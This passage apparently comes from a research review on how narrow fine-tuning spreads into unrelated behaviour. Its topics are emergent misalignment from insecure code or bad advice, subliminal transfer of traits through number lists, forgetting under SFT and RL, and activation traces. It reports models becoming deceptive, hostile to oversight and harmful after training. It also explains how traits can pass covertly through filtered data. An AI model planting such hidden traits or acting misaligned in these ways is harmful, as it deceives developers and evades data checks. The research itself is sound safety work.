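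Several findings fit this picture. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to cause broad misalignment. Such an adapter can only add multiples of one fixed direction to the output of the matrix it modifies, so it is unlikely to build a complex new mechanism and probably relies on something the model already has. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that a search for narrower solutions using different training schedules found no strong runs that were better aligned on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This is weak evidence that no narrow solution exists, though, and the easier-solution account predicts that one does.

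Drake and Eberstadt found narrower solutions by giving training more freedom. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA corrections of increasing rank (the number of independent directions a correction can use). The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which has the most freedom, produced 0.3% over four runs, compared with 3.4% for LoRA at rank 32. They conclude that training with a tightly limited correction reuses the existing trait, while training with more freedom can produce a mechanism for the narrow task.

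The rank results also qualify the claim that the broad solution has the lower loss. The rank-64 corrections spread less than the rank-1 corrections and fitted the training data better. The broad solution may therefore have the lowest loss only when the weights can change in limited ways. But the rank-64 corrections had also learned more from the data overall, so rank may not be the whole explanation. The two smaller models in the same family showed no such trend.

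Training on bad medical advice didn't follow this pattern either. It made about 22% of answers misaligned under full fine-tuning, even though that method can change every weight. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a narrow solution is easier to build when the training data is far from the misalignment trait in the model's representations, as insecure code is, and harder when the data is close. This would combine the easier-solution account with a form of the nearby-features account. So far, the evidence comes from one family of models.

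### One structure or several?

If different kinds of harmful training strengthen the same trait, they should change the model in the same direction. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random LoRA corrections. Training on financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and training on medical advice had a smaller effect of the same kind on answers to financial questions.

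Drake and Eberstadt reached a different conclusion. For each kind of training data, they found the direction separating misaligned from aligned answers, then discounted the variation common to most activations, much as ROME's formula does for keys. This lowered the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The most similar remaining pair was code and medicine, at 0.27, and the other pairs were at or below 0.12. For comparison, directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had a similarity of 0.75 to 0.84.

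An intervention supported the view that there are several structures and that no single direction controls them all. Removing a medical model's own misalignment direction cut its misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, but removing the direction from insecure code had no such effect. The structures do have something in common, since a direction from one model could cause some misalignment in another that shared only its pretraining, at a rate of 2.8% compared with 1.1% for random directions.

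Nadaf compared the overall shift in activations, while Drake and Eberstadt compared only what separated bad answers from good ones. The overall shifts could look similar because the three kinds of advice have the same format and tone, although Nadaf subtracted a component common to all the shifts. For preventing the spread, the intervention matters more than either score, because it shows that suppressing one known direction may not protect against training on a different subject.

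### Weights that different subjects share

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for sharing in individual weights. By the same reasoning as for a small training step, setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by approximately

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

They calculated this for harmful answers and marked the weights whose removal would most reduce the likelihood of those answers. They then set the marked weights to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

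In three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, removing about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks designed to get around refusals. The models mostly kept their general abilities, with the largest losses in following instructions. Removing weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so harmful answers on different subjects depend partly on the same weights. These weights hardly overlapped with those for answering trivia questions.

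This separation is not a general property of language models. The same method could not isolate factual knowledge, and it separated harmful from harmless behaviour much better in models that had already had safety training. Even where the method worked, the altered models refused more harmless requests for financial advice, probably because these resemble requests that safety training had taught them to refuse.

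Orgad and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They used a fine-tuned model's bad answers to identify weights, removed those weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned it on the same kind of bad advice. Broad misalignment fell in every model and subject. It also fell in most cases when the weights came from one subject, such as medicine, and the fine-tuning data from another, such as finance. Removing random weights of similar size had no such effect.

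The altered models still learned to give the narrow bad advice, and a separate judge scored them almost the same on it as unaltered models. This is probably the best evidence that the narrow behaviour and its spread to other subjects are mechanistically separable. It is more informative than Nadaf's removal experiment, where both disappeared together. The separation was imperfect, since removing the weights for dangerous sports advice noticeably harmed one model's coding.

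Removing the weights for answering harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much less than removing the weights identified for emergent misalignment itself. These results do not suggest that a single mechanism produces all harmful behaviour. They fit Betley and colleagues' finding that models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests.

### What remains contested

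All three explanations can be partly true, because they concern different steps. Fine-tuning may change a persona feature, that feature may be easy to reach because it lies close to features of the training data, and changing it may be the most efficient way to reduce the loss because it strongly affects the output. All three attribute the spread to something the subjects share in the model before fine-tuning, and none requires an accidental overlap. An engineer would therefore learn more by asking what kind of assistant would write the training answers than by asking what the answers are about.

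Researchers disagree about how much each step contributes. Nobody has yet shown that changing the distance between two features changes the spread. It is also unclear how many distinct traits are involved and why removing a trait during training prevents misalignment while steering away from one can increase it.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) conclude that the cause remains unresolved. The explanations make competing predictions, but each is based on a different combination of models, training data and code, so the existing results don't show which is right. The usual measure, a single rate of misaligned answers, is part of the difficulty. The team fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate often differed greatly in which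 behaviours had changed. Two experiments that both find 20% misalignment may therefore have produced different effects, and an explanation that fits one may not fit the other.

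## Can data that never mentions a trait teach it?

The narrow datasets discussed so far all contained something a careful reader could connect with the behaviour that spread, such as flawed code, bad advice or a political slant. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who introduced the effect in 2025, gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the model the teacher was made from, on those lists. In an example from Willison's *Subliminal Learning* (2025), the teacher continues 693, 738, 556 with 347 and 982. When asked for their favourite animal, the original model answers "dolphin" and the student answers "owl".

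The usual procedure keeps only answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students of misaligned teachers also gave more harmful answers, even after researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful references had survived the filter. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify which ones were associated with a trait better than chance.

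The effect varies widely in size. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, obtained it for more animals in the same model. After training on 10,000 lists from a teacher that loved wolves, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's default prompt. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect also required the teacher and student to be very similar networks, such as two versions of one model.

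### Why copying a teacher on any input moves the student towards it

A short derivation shows why the subject of the data might not matter. Suppose the student starts with weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave it the trait. For a given input, let J be the matrix of rates at which each output changes as each weight increases. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ.

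Suppose the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its gradient is approximately −JᵀJΔ, so one step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by

step ≈ η JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step with Δ is

Δ · step ≈ η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length is never negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or perpendicular to it if the teacher's outputs on this input have not changed. This holds whatever the input is about. The dot product of the gradients from two arbitrary training examples can have either sign, but here the teacher's outputs rule out a negative sign.

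Suppose a network has two weights and one output, with Δ = (0.3, 0.1) and J = (1, 1), so the teacher's output is 0.4 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is (0.04, 0.04), and its dot product with Δ is 0.016, or 0.1 × 0.4². If the first weight alone sets the fondness for owls, the teacher's fondness has risen by 0.3 and the student's rises by 0.04. If fondness instead equals the first weight minus twice the second, the teacher's has risen by 0.1, but the student's falls by 0.04.

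So a step towards the teacher does not guarantee a step towards every trait the teacher has. The theorem by Cloud and colleagues, restated in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), covers the case where the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step. In that case, Δ points in the direction that improves the trait fastest, and the student's first step cannot make the trait worse.

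The theorem covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on digits, the student classified 55% of them correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

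During this training, the gradient for copying the teacher and the gradient for classifying digits had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, and it was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component whenever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still copied the extra outputs just as well. This is a warning about reading near-perpendicular gradients as independence. The overlaps of up to 0.03 that Kim and colleagues found between datasets with different tasks and formats looked negligible, but a smaller overlap was enough here because it mostly had the same sign. (Cosine similarities from such different networks are only roughly comparable.)

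The theorem also assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. In the same kind of digit experiment, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) found that students stayed at chance when the teacher had started from different random weights. Brockers and colleagues found that students could still learn digits with different hidden layers, or even a different architecture, if the output layers matched and there were enough extra outputs. Students with a mismatched digit output layer stayed at chance.

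The formula also doesn't predict the size of the effect. Madl trained students on 54 kinds of noise and found that ‖JΔ‖², the quantity that the theorem guarantees to be positive, was almost unrelated to their accuracy on digits, with a rank correlation of −0.10 when Δ was scaled to length 1. Accuracy was much more closely related to the cosine similarity between the student's first step and Δ, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

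### A prompt that works like steering

The derivation doesn't apply directly to a teacher that loves owls only because a prompt tells it to, since its weights are the same as the student's and Δ is therefore zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers this case. A prompt about loving cats shifts the model's activations by roughly the same vector on every input, much as steering would. That vector makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student can predict those numbers better by learning a similar vector, which then makes it favour cats too.

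Several interventions support this. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, students picked up almost none of the trait. When they steered the teacher with the vector instead of prompting it, students did pick up the trait. Reversing the student's learned shift removed over half of the trait, so this direction explains much, but not all, of the effect. Across 16 animals, the strength of steering correlated at 0.75 with how often the student named the animal. Steering could not make the original model favour four of the animals, and preferences for those four did not transfer.

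On this account, numbers and cats lack activation independence, because moving the activations along one direction changes the model's output on both. The effect on numbers is specific to the model, which would explain why another model doesn't pick up the trait from them. Vectors from OLMo-3 made OLMo-3 worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher.

The choice of optimizer also matters. Blank and colleagues got transfer only with an optimizer such as Adam, not with the plain gradient descent used in the derivation. They mention that another group got plain gradient descent to work after tuning, but could not reproduce that result.

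### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate ranks, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, and it vanished under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* is a direct reply. It tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, since lower ranks needed larger rates. With this tuning and 10,000 examples, low ranks transferred the trait, but rank 256 and full fine-tuning still did not. With 250,000 examples, every rank transferred it, and full fine-tuning came close as the data grew towards a million. More passes over the same data were a poor substitute for more examples, as 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800 different ones.

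Some of the negative results may arise because researchers measure the trait by counting sampled answers, which can miss early changes in the model's probabilities. In one full fine-tuning run, the model almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" rose smoothly from the start.

LoRA seems to strengthen the effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, with tuned learning rates, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, and that it was stronger with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in three settings. The trend is less settled outside number lists. The reply to Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose with rank when the student learned from ordinary preference data selected to suit the trait. "Artefact" is therefore too strong, but an engineer who uses LoRA on number lists can expect the effect with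 much less data. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar pattern with insecure code in their largest model, where tightly limited corrections spread misalignment the most.

Nief and colleagues also claim that the effect depends on context, and this second claim doesn't rest on rank. They trained one wolf student with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that introduces the model as Qwen. It named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and in 12.9% without a system prompt. A student trained with a prompt introducing it as ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of answers with the ChatGPT prompt and in 0.9% with the Qwen prompt.

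Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen". When they applied it everywhere except that word, the effect disappeared or weakened greatly. With an empty system prompt, the effect depended instead on the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Training and testing without a template removed the effect. Subliminal learning is therefore fragile in experiments, but perhaps less so in practice, because chat models normally see the same template in training and in use.

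### Do numbers and animals share output vectors?

Another explanation is that the link is in the model's final layer. A language model scores each possible next token (a word, part of a word or number) by taking the dot product of its last activations with that token's output vector. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so the output vectors overlap. According to the token entanglement hypothesis, raising the score of "owl" therefore also raises the scores of certain numbers, and training on those numbers raises the score of "owl". This would be interference between output vectors rather than features.

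Madl found that overlap between tokens' output vectors can transmit a preference. In one experiment, the teacher strongly favoured a single token, such as "seven". The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for all tokens except "seven", which the loss excluded. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability of "seven" still rose from under 0.0001 to about 0.5. It fell below 0.001 when Madl removed the part of the token's output vector that it shared with its nearest neighbours. Removing a random part of equal dimension had no effect.

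Madl then replaced the token's output vector in a trained student with each of 27 substitutes, keeping the rest of the student fixed, and measured the token's score. Training had raised the score more for substitutes that overlapped more with the neighbours (rank correlation 0.73), but the token's final probability did not always rise with the overlap.

This is good evidence that removing a word from the data doesn't remove a preference for it, but weak evidence about whether data on an unrelated subject can teach a trait. The nearest neighbours of "seven" include "six", "eight" and "nine", so the data still contained tokens related to the trait. When Madl used a favourite digit as the trait and number sequences as the data, as in the original experiments, the average probability reached only 0.017. Madl does not claim that entanglement is the main way traits are transmitted with number sequences.

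The evidence that output vectors link numbers to animals is even weaker. Blank and colleagues cite a study in which subliminal learning persisted after Schrodi and colleagues excluded entangled tokens from training. Schrodi's team attributes the effect to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Brockers and colleagues put these at around 5% of tokens.

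In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) examined overlap and causal control separately by telling models to love a particular number and then asking for their favourite animal. Across 18 animals, the correlation between output-vector overlap and the animal's score averaged 0.188 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.108 in the version with 70 billion weights. Velmurugan also copied activations halfway through the network from one number prompt to another. On a scale where 1 means that the answer fully follows the copied activations, the smaller model scored 0.04 and the larger one 0.77. In the larger model, the number's effect was therefore largely fixed well before the output layer, and overlap was a weaker predictor of the answer. The study trained neither model, so its results limit the entanglement explanation but don't test how students learn.

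### Related traits move together

The student's preferences change systematically, even though the link between numbers and a trait may be arbitrary. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) used sets of 30 traits, such as favourite colours, cities or animals. They trained one student for each teacher and measured how the log probability of all 30 answers changed. In all 30 settings, which covered five models and several kinds of data, answers related to the teacher's trait gained more on average than unrelated ones.

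Sometimes a related trait gained much more than the teacher's own. When the teacher's favourite colour was vermilion, the log probability of "red" rose by 10.89 compared with a control student, while that of "vermilion" rose by only 0.16. In 678 of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. The teacher's trait still came first in about 25% of tests, roughly seven times as often as it would if gains were random across the 30 answers.

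Zhao and Zhong also compared six ways of predicting these patterns. Steering the original model with the vector from the teacher's prompt predicted them best, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings. The three measures based on entangled numbers had correlations of at most 0.44, often close to zero. These results fit the steering account better than the token entanglement account, though they are only correlational.

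Meaning therefore helps predict what a student will pick up only if the teacher's trait is known. A list of numbers is as unrelated to green as it is to Tokyo, so its meaning does not help someone who has only the data.

### How much does this matter for ordinary fine-tuning?

The effect of unrelated data by itself is clearest in an experiment without a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on lists from a random number generator. They used gradient dot products to estimate how far training on each number would push the model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal. The model gave that answer 17% of the time before training. Training raised this to 80% when the loss excluded the 27% of numbers estimated to push hardest against the answer, and lowered it to about zero when the loss excluded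 those estimated to push hardest towards it.

Random numbers contain no leftover references to elephants, so imperfect filtering can't explain this result. The most effective numbers also differed between models and even between training runs with the same recipe, like the accidental connections in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues. The result is strong evidence against the strong form of the inference, although Long and Paulo describe it as preliminary.

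Their controls favour the weak form. Elephants made up about 18 to 21% of answers after training on all the numbers or on all but a random selection of them. Individual numbers raise or lower the preference for elephants, but these effects nearly cancel in unselected data. Numbers and animals then look independent only because of this cancellation, which can fail when the data are selected in a consistent direction.

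A teacher with a trait provides such a selection, and developers often train models on the outputs of earlier versions. The effect extends beyond numbers to text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases, though no human checked that they were faithful. Two of five animal preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not detectably. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass to a student through a judge model's scores, but found no transfer when the judge and student came from different models.

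For most other fine-tuning, the risk is probably small. Most demonstrations depend on the data coming from a model with the same starting weights as the one being trained, which isn't true of text from people or an unrelated model. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that these demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. Most also involve harmless preferences in small models, under conditions that researchers chose to make the effect visible. The main risk comes from training a model on large amounts of output from a closely related model. In that case, checking the data for mentions of a trait offers little protection, and an engineer would learn more from testing the model that generated it.

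## When does a narrow change stay narrow, and can that be predicted?

Published cases where narrow training affects unrelated behavior show what can happen but not how often. Researchers publish these cases because the effect surprised them, while a company that fine-tunes a model on customer emails and notices no other change has little reason to write a paper.

Even a large benchmark can have this bias. Domingues and colleagues chose their 13 harmful datasets from those that earlier work had found to cause emergent misalignment, and they used the most overt version of each, so their averages can't serve as a base rate. Comparisons within the benchmark are more useful because they show which conditions keep a change narrow.

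### The same questions with good answers

For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained every model on a matched control, which pairs the same prompts with good answers. One copy of a model might learn wrong answers to questions about car repair, for example, while another copy learns correct answers to the same questions. They then tested both copies on about 3,200 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out any prompts on the training subject. For each behaviour they calculated

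shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means the behaviour is as common as before, and a shift of 1 means every scored answer now shows it. The division makes changes look larger when a behaviour was already common. Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers about 70% of the time before any training, so an increase of 12 percentage points counts as a shift of more than 0.4.

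| Behaviour | Shift after harmful answers | Shift after good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to human oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Flattery | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |

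This is good evidence for the weak form of the inference, at least when the training answers are harmless. Only one of the 104 control models had an average shift above 0.09. It was a version of Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, the only control that shares hardly any prompts with its harmful counterpart.

However, the controls may make harmless training look safer than it is. The models could probably already give good answers to most of these questions, so training had little to change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions in an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some on subjects other than chemistry.

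### Which models resisted?

In the benchmark, the average shift after harmful training ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The models ranked similarly whatever the training subject, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between datasets. The shift in a model's behaviour after training on bad financial advice is therefore a reasonable guide to the shift after training on bad legal advice. Comparing the topics of the training data and the test questions would not reveal these differences between models.

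The two most resistant models are doubtful examples of a change that stayed narrow. Two of the datasets directly train hallucination and flattery, and Domingues and colleagues tested whether the models showed these habits on new subjects. Hallucination shifted by 0.48 to 1.00 in six of the models, but by 0.01 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.00 in Qwen3.8-27B. Either these two models confined the habit to the subjects they were trained on, or they barely learned it. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because most of its layers use a different design, and LoRA didn't modify some parts of those layers.

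Six of the eight models kept their general abilities, with average scores on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions changing by less than two points. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points and Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7, so some of Ministral's large shift may be general damage. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.3 points. The share of coherent answers changed much more, falling by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B even though its ability scores rose slightly. The behaviour scores exclude incoherent answers, so they measure only part of the training's effect on that model.

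Topic only partly predicted the losses in ability. The averages above exclude the training subject, where the largest loss occurred. Across the eight models, training on wrong mathematics lowered the school mathematics score by 22.6 points and barely changed the other two scores. But training on wrong legal advice lowered accuracy on science questions by 10.6 points, while training on wrong science answers lowered it by 1.9, the opposite of what one would expect from the topics. Each combination of model and dataset had a single training run, so the exact numbers may change if the training is repeated.

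Whether a change looks narrow also depends on the test. After training on insecure code, the open models gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but they shifted by 0.18 in discrimination on the benchmark's own prompts.

### Forgetting by training method

Fine-tuning more often aims to teach a new skill than a bad habit, and the usual worry then is that the model will lose old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from a dataset, with reinforcement learning, which here rewarded the model's own correct answers. They used each method to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare ones that had learned the new task equally well.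 To measure forgetting, they used six tests of unrelated abilities, including MMLU and tests of common sense and programming.

With reinforcement learning, scores on these tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, they fell substantially, and after training on mathematics they fell sharply even when the new skill improved only a little. The result was similar for a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was tested on opening and closing drawers. Both methods taught the same subjects, so the subject can't explain why supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting.

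Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and pushes it away from wrong ones. A group led by Lai, which found the same advantage at about the same time, attributed it to the push away from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning did. Training the model on outside answers while pushing it away from wrong ones caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. So the advantage seems to come from using the model's own answers.

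Their explanation is that a model's own answers pull it less far from where it started. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y before training and q(y) is its probability after. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and the model initially gives A 45% of the time, B 5% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. Rewarding any correct answer might raise A to 88.2% and B to 9.8%, leaving 2% wrong, for a divergence of 1.27. Training on a dataset that always gives B as the answer might instead produce 1% for A, 97% for B and 2% wrong. The model is just as accurate, but the divergence is 3.17 because the probability of A has fallen from 45% to 1%.

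Shenfeld and colleagues tested this measure on a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change explained 34 to 58%, depending on how they measured it, and the change in activations explained 52 to 55%. When they chose the supervised labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that the answers a model learns matter more for forgetting than the training method.

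In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation. It is convenient because measuring it requires only the new task, with no list of old skills to protect. But it predicts only the total loss of ability, not which abilities will suffer. The comparison also pools the six tests, so it doesn't show whether related abilities suffered more than distant ones. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on one task damages performance on others, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

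Training that preserves a model's old skills can still spill over in other ways. A model can keep all its MMLU scores and still change its style on every subject. OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins from reinforcement learning, and the habit spread outside the setting where OpenAI had rewarded it.

### Changes inside that hardly show outside

Training can change behaviour narrowly while changing weights throughout the network, as reinforcement learning appears to do. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning alters only a small fraction of a model's weights, which might have explained why it spares unrelated skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trace this finding to a number format that rounds very small updates to zero. With a more precise format, the models performed just as well, and the changes were no longer limited to a small fraction of the weights.

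Conversely, narrow training can alter activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such changes in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. The models had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word in a guessing game or, in one case, a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

The method needs no access to the training data. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample, and averaged the difference at each position:

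trace = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

If fine-tuning had affected only text on its own subject, this average should contain little about that subject. They checked this with a tool that converts an activation vector into the words it most resembles, and by steering the fine-tuned model with the average. For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about a "cozy cat coffee".

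Minder and colleagues then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. After up to five exchanges with the model, the agent identified the general subject or aim in 91% of cases. A similar agent without the activation traces did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 exchanges.

The trace also affected what the models did. When Minder and colleagues reset the activations along the trace's direction to their original values, three small models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them also became slightly better at predicting unrelated text, so the trace had been making those predictions slightly worse. In the third, resetting the trace's direction affected unrelated text no more than resetting a comparison direction did. A readable trace therefore signals possible spillover, but its effect on distant subjects can be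 small.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking everywhere, because the data includes no other subjects on which this would raise the loss. To counter this, they mixed ordinary text into the training data. Adding only 4,000 ordinary samples to 40,000 about false facts weakened the traces considerably. With 80,000 ordinary samples, the text that the models produced with steering resembled the fine-tuning data about as little as the text they produced without it.

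Mixing also made the models absorb the false facts less well, especially Llama-3.2-1B, where the traces faded fastest. Mixing may therefore have reduced the traces partly because the models learned less. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace, so the models that researchers train on a single narrow subject may show stronger traces than models that companies fine-tune on varied material.

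### Surprising words turn up elsewhere

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to predict, before training, which data will cause unwanted side effects, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They wrote 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 key words from four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. In one text, people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin.

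Sun and colleagues call this priming, and score it as

priming = average of (probability of the word after training / probability before)

over prompts that the new text says nothing about. They trained a separate copy of the model on each text. Among the properties they measured beforehand, the best predictor of priming was the probability that the original model gave to the key word at its place in the new text. Words with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while more expected words caused very little. The pattern held in models from three families. Three presentations of a text, one every 20 training steps, were enough to produce it.

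An earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), found something similar with numbers. After a model learned the false fact that mammals first appeared on Earth 79 million years ago, it also gave 79 as their running speed. Facts that contradicted the model's knowledge spread much more than mundane facts or randomly jumbled ones.

One possible reason is that training must raise a surprising word's log-probability more to make the word nearly certain. The increase needed is about −ln p, where p is the word's initial probability. This is 2.3 for a word with a probability of 0.1 and 11.5 for one with a probability of 0.00001. If a fifth of this increase carried over to other prompts, the first word would become about 1.6 times as likely there, and the second ten times as likely.

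The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In Google's PaLM 2, priming rose together with memorisation of the text during the first five training steps, but in Llama and Gemma models it did not. The explanation also predicts a gradual increase, with no threshold.

There is better evidence that surprise itself matters. Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that caused the most priming, adding descriptions that led up to the key word and made it less surprising. This cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, and the model again retained what it had learned. Learning a fact and overusing its key word must therefore depend partly on different updates.

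Topic still mattered a great deal. Most tests stayed within a theme, where a text about one colour affected other statements about colour. When the prompts came from a different theme, such as countries or jobs, priming was much weaker, though still present. This supports the weak form of the inference. It also suggests using topic as a rough guide to where a word may appear and the word's prior probability as a guide to how strong the priming will be.

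### Can the original model's activations predict harmful answers?

After fine-tuning on bad advice, a model may answer one unrelated question harmfully and another normally. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the original model's activations can help predict which questions will get harmful answers. They recorded the activations on each test question before fine-tuning and measured how strongly these activations pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a linear model to predict from these 150 numbers how harmless each answer would be after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

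The predictions explained 22 to 52% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. On 1,414 ordinary user questions, they were typically off by about 20 points, compared with 26.5 for always predicting the average score.

This isn't a forecast, because fitting the linear model requires scored answers from a model that has already had the harmful training. An engineer could use it to find other questions worth checking, but not to decide whether to train. Part of its accuracy may also come from detecting questions that tend to get harmful answers from any model without safety training. The pretrained model had no safety training, and its scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the scores after fine-tuning, which is consistent with this explanation. Activations also reflect a question's topic, so the result doesn't show that they predict better than topic would.

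A second measure needs no fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues found the 128 main directions in which the training prompts' activations vary, and calculated

overlap = length of the test prompt's activation within those directions / its full length

after subtracting the training average. Test prompts with more overlap later shifted in ways that more closely resembled the shifts on training prompts. Using the activation at a prompt's last token, overlap explained 84% of the variation in this resemblance halfway through the network, but only 26% at the final layer. Overlap with random directions explained 3 to 4%. The measure predicts a change in activations, though, and a prompt's activations can shift without its answer becoming harmful.

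### Accuracy and cost

| Measure | What it requires | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key word's prior probability (Sun and colleagues) | One pass of the original model over the new text | How far the word spreads to other contexts | Little priming above about 0.001 |
| KL divergence on the new task (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Answers from the model during or after training | Total loss of unrelated abilities | 71% of variation in language models |
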